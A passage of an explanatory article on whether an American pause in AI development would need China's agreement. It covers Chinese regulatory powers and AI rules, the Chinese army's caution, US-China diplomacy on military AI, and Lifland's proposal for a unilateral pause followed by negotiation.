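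These facts show that a Chinese company could not hold out against its government, but not that the government would refuse to slow down. A state with that much control can also stop its companies. Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments firm Ant Group two days before trading was due to start in 2020, and in 2021 they banned most for-profit school tutoring. If Beijing agreed to a limit on AI training, it could probably impose it on private developers faster than Washington could. It is much harder to know whether Beijing would also restrain a secret military project, and American officials would want a way to check.

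China has already delayed AI products for its own reasons. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a security assessment and registration for public AI services that could sway public opinion, and companies such as Baidu waited for approval before opening their chatbots to everyone. But the rules are largely about political content, and they exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model for internal use without breaking them. Chinese officials have since published a voluntary safety framework that discusses loss of human control, and 17 Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

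The Chinese army also has practical reasons for caution. Sam Bresnick, another Georgetown researcher, reviewed articles by Chinese defence experts and found that many of the experts worried about poor data, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust. American officials who cite Chinese speed as a reason to test less may be competing with an army that has the same problems.

The United States and China both have mixed diplomatic records. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026, neither country joined a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. That September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not slow AI development, but planning one suggests that the two governments do not intend to ignore each other's safety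 problems.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The plan's weakness is that Chinese developers might use the pause to catch up while their government negotiated.

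Whether a pause needs China's agreement depends on its length. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and chip controls may lengthen that lead. Even if all six weeks of Anthropic's delay counted as lost time, they would use up less than a quarter of a six-month lead, so a delay of that size doesn't need China's agreement. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and no American lead is long enough to cover that.
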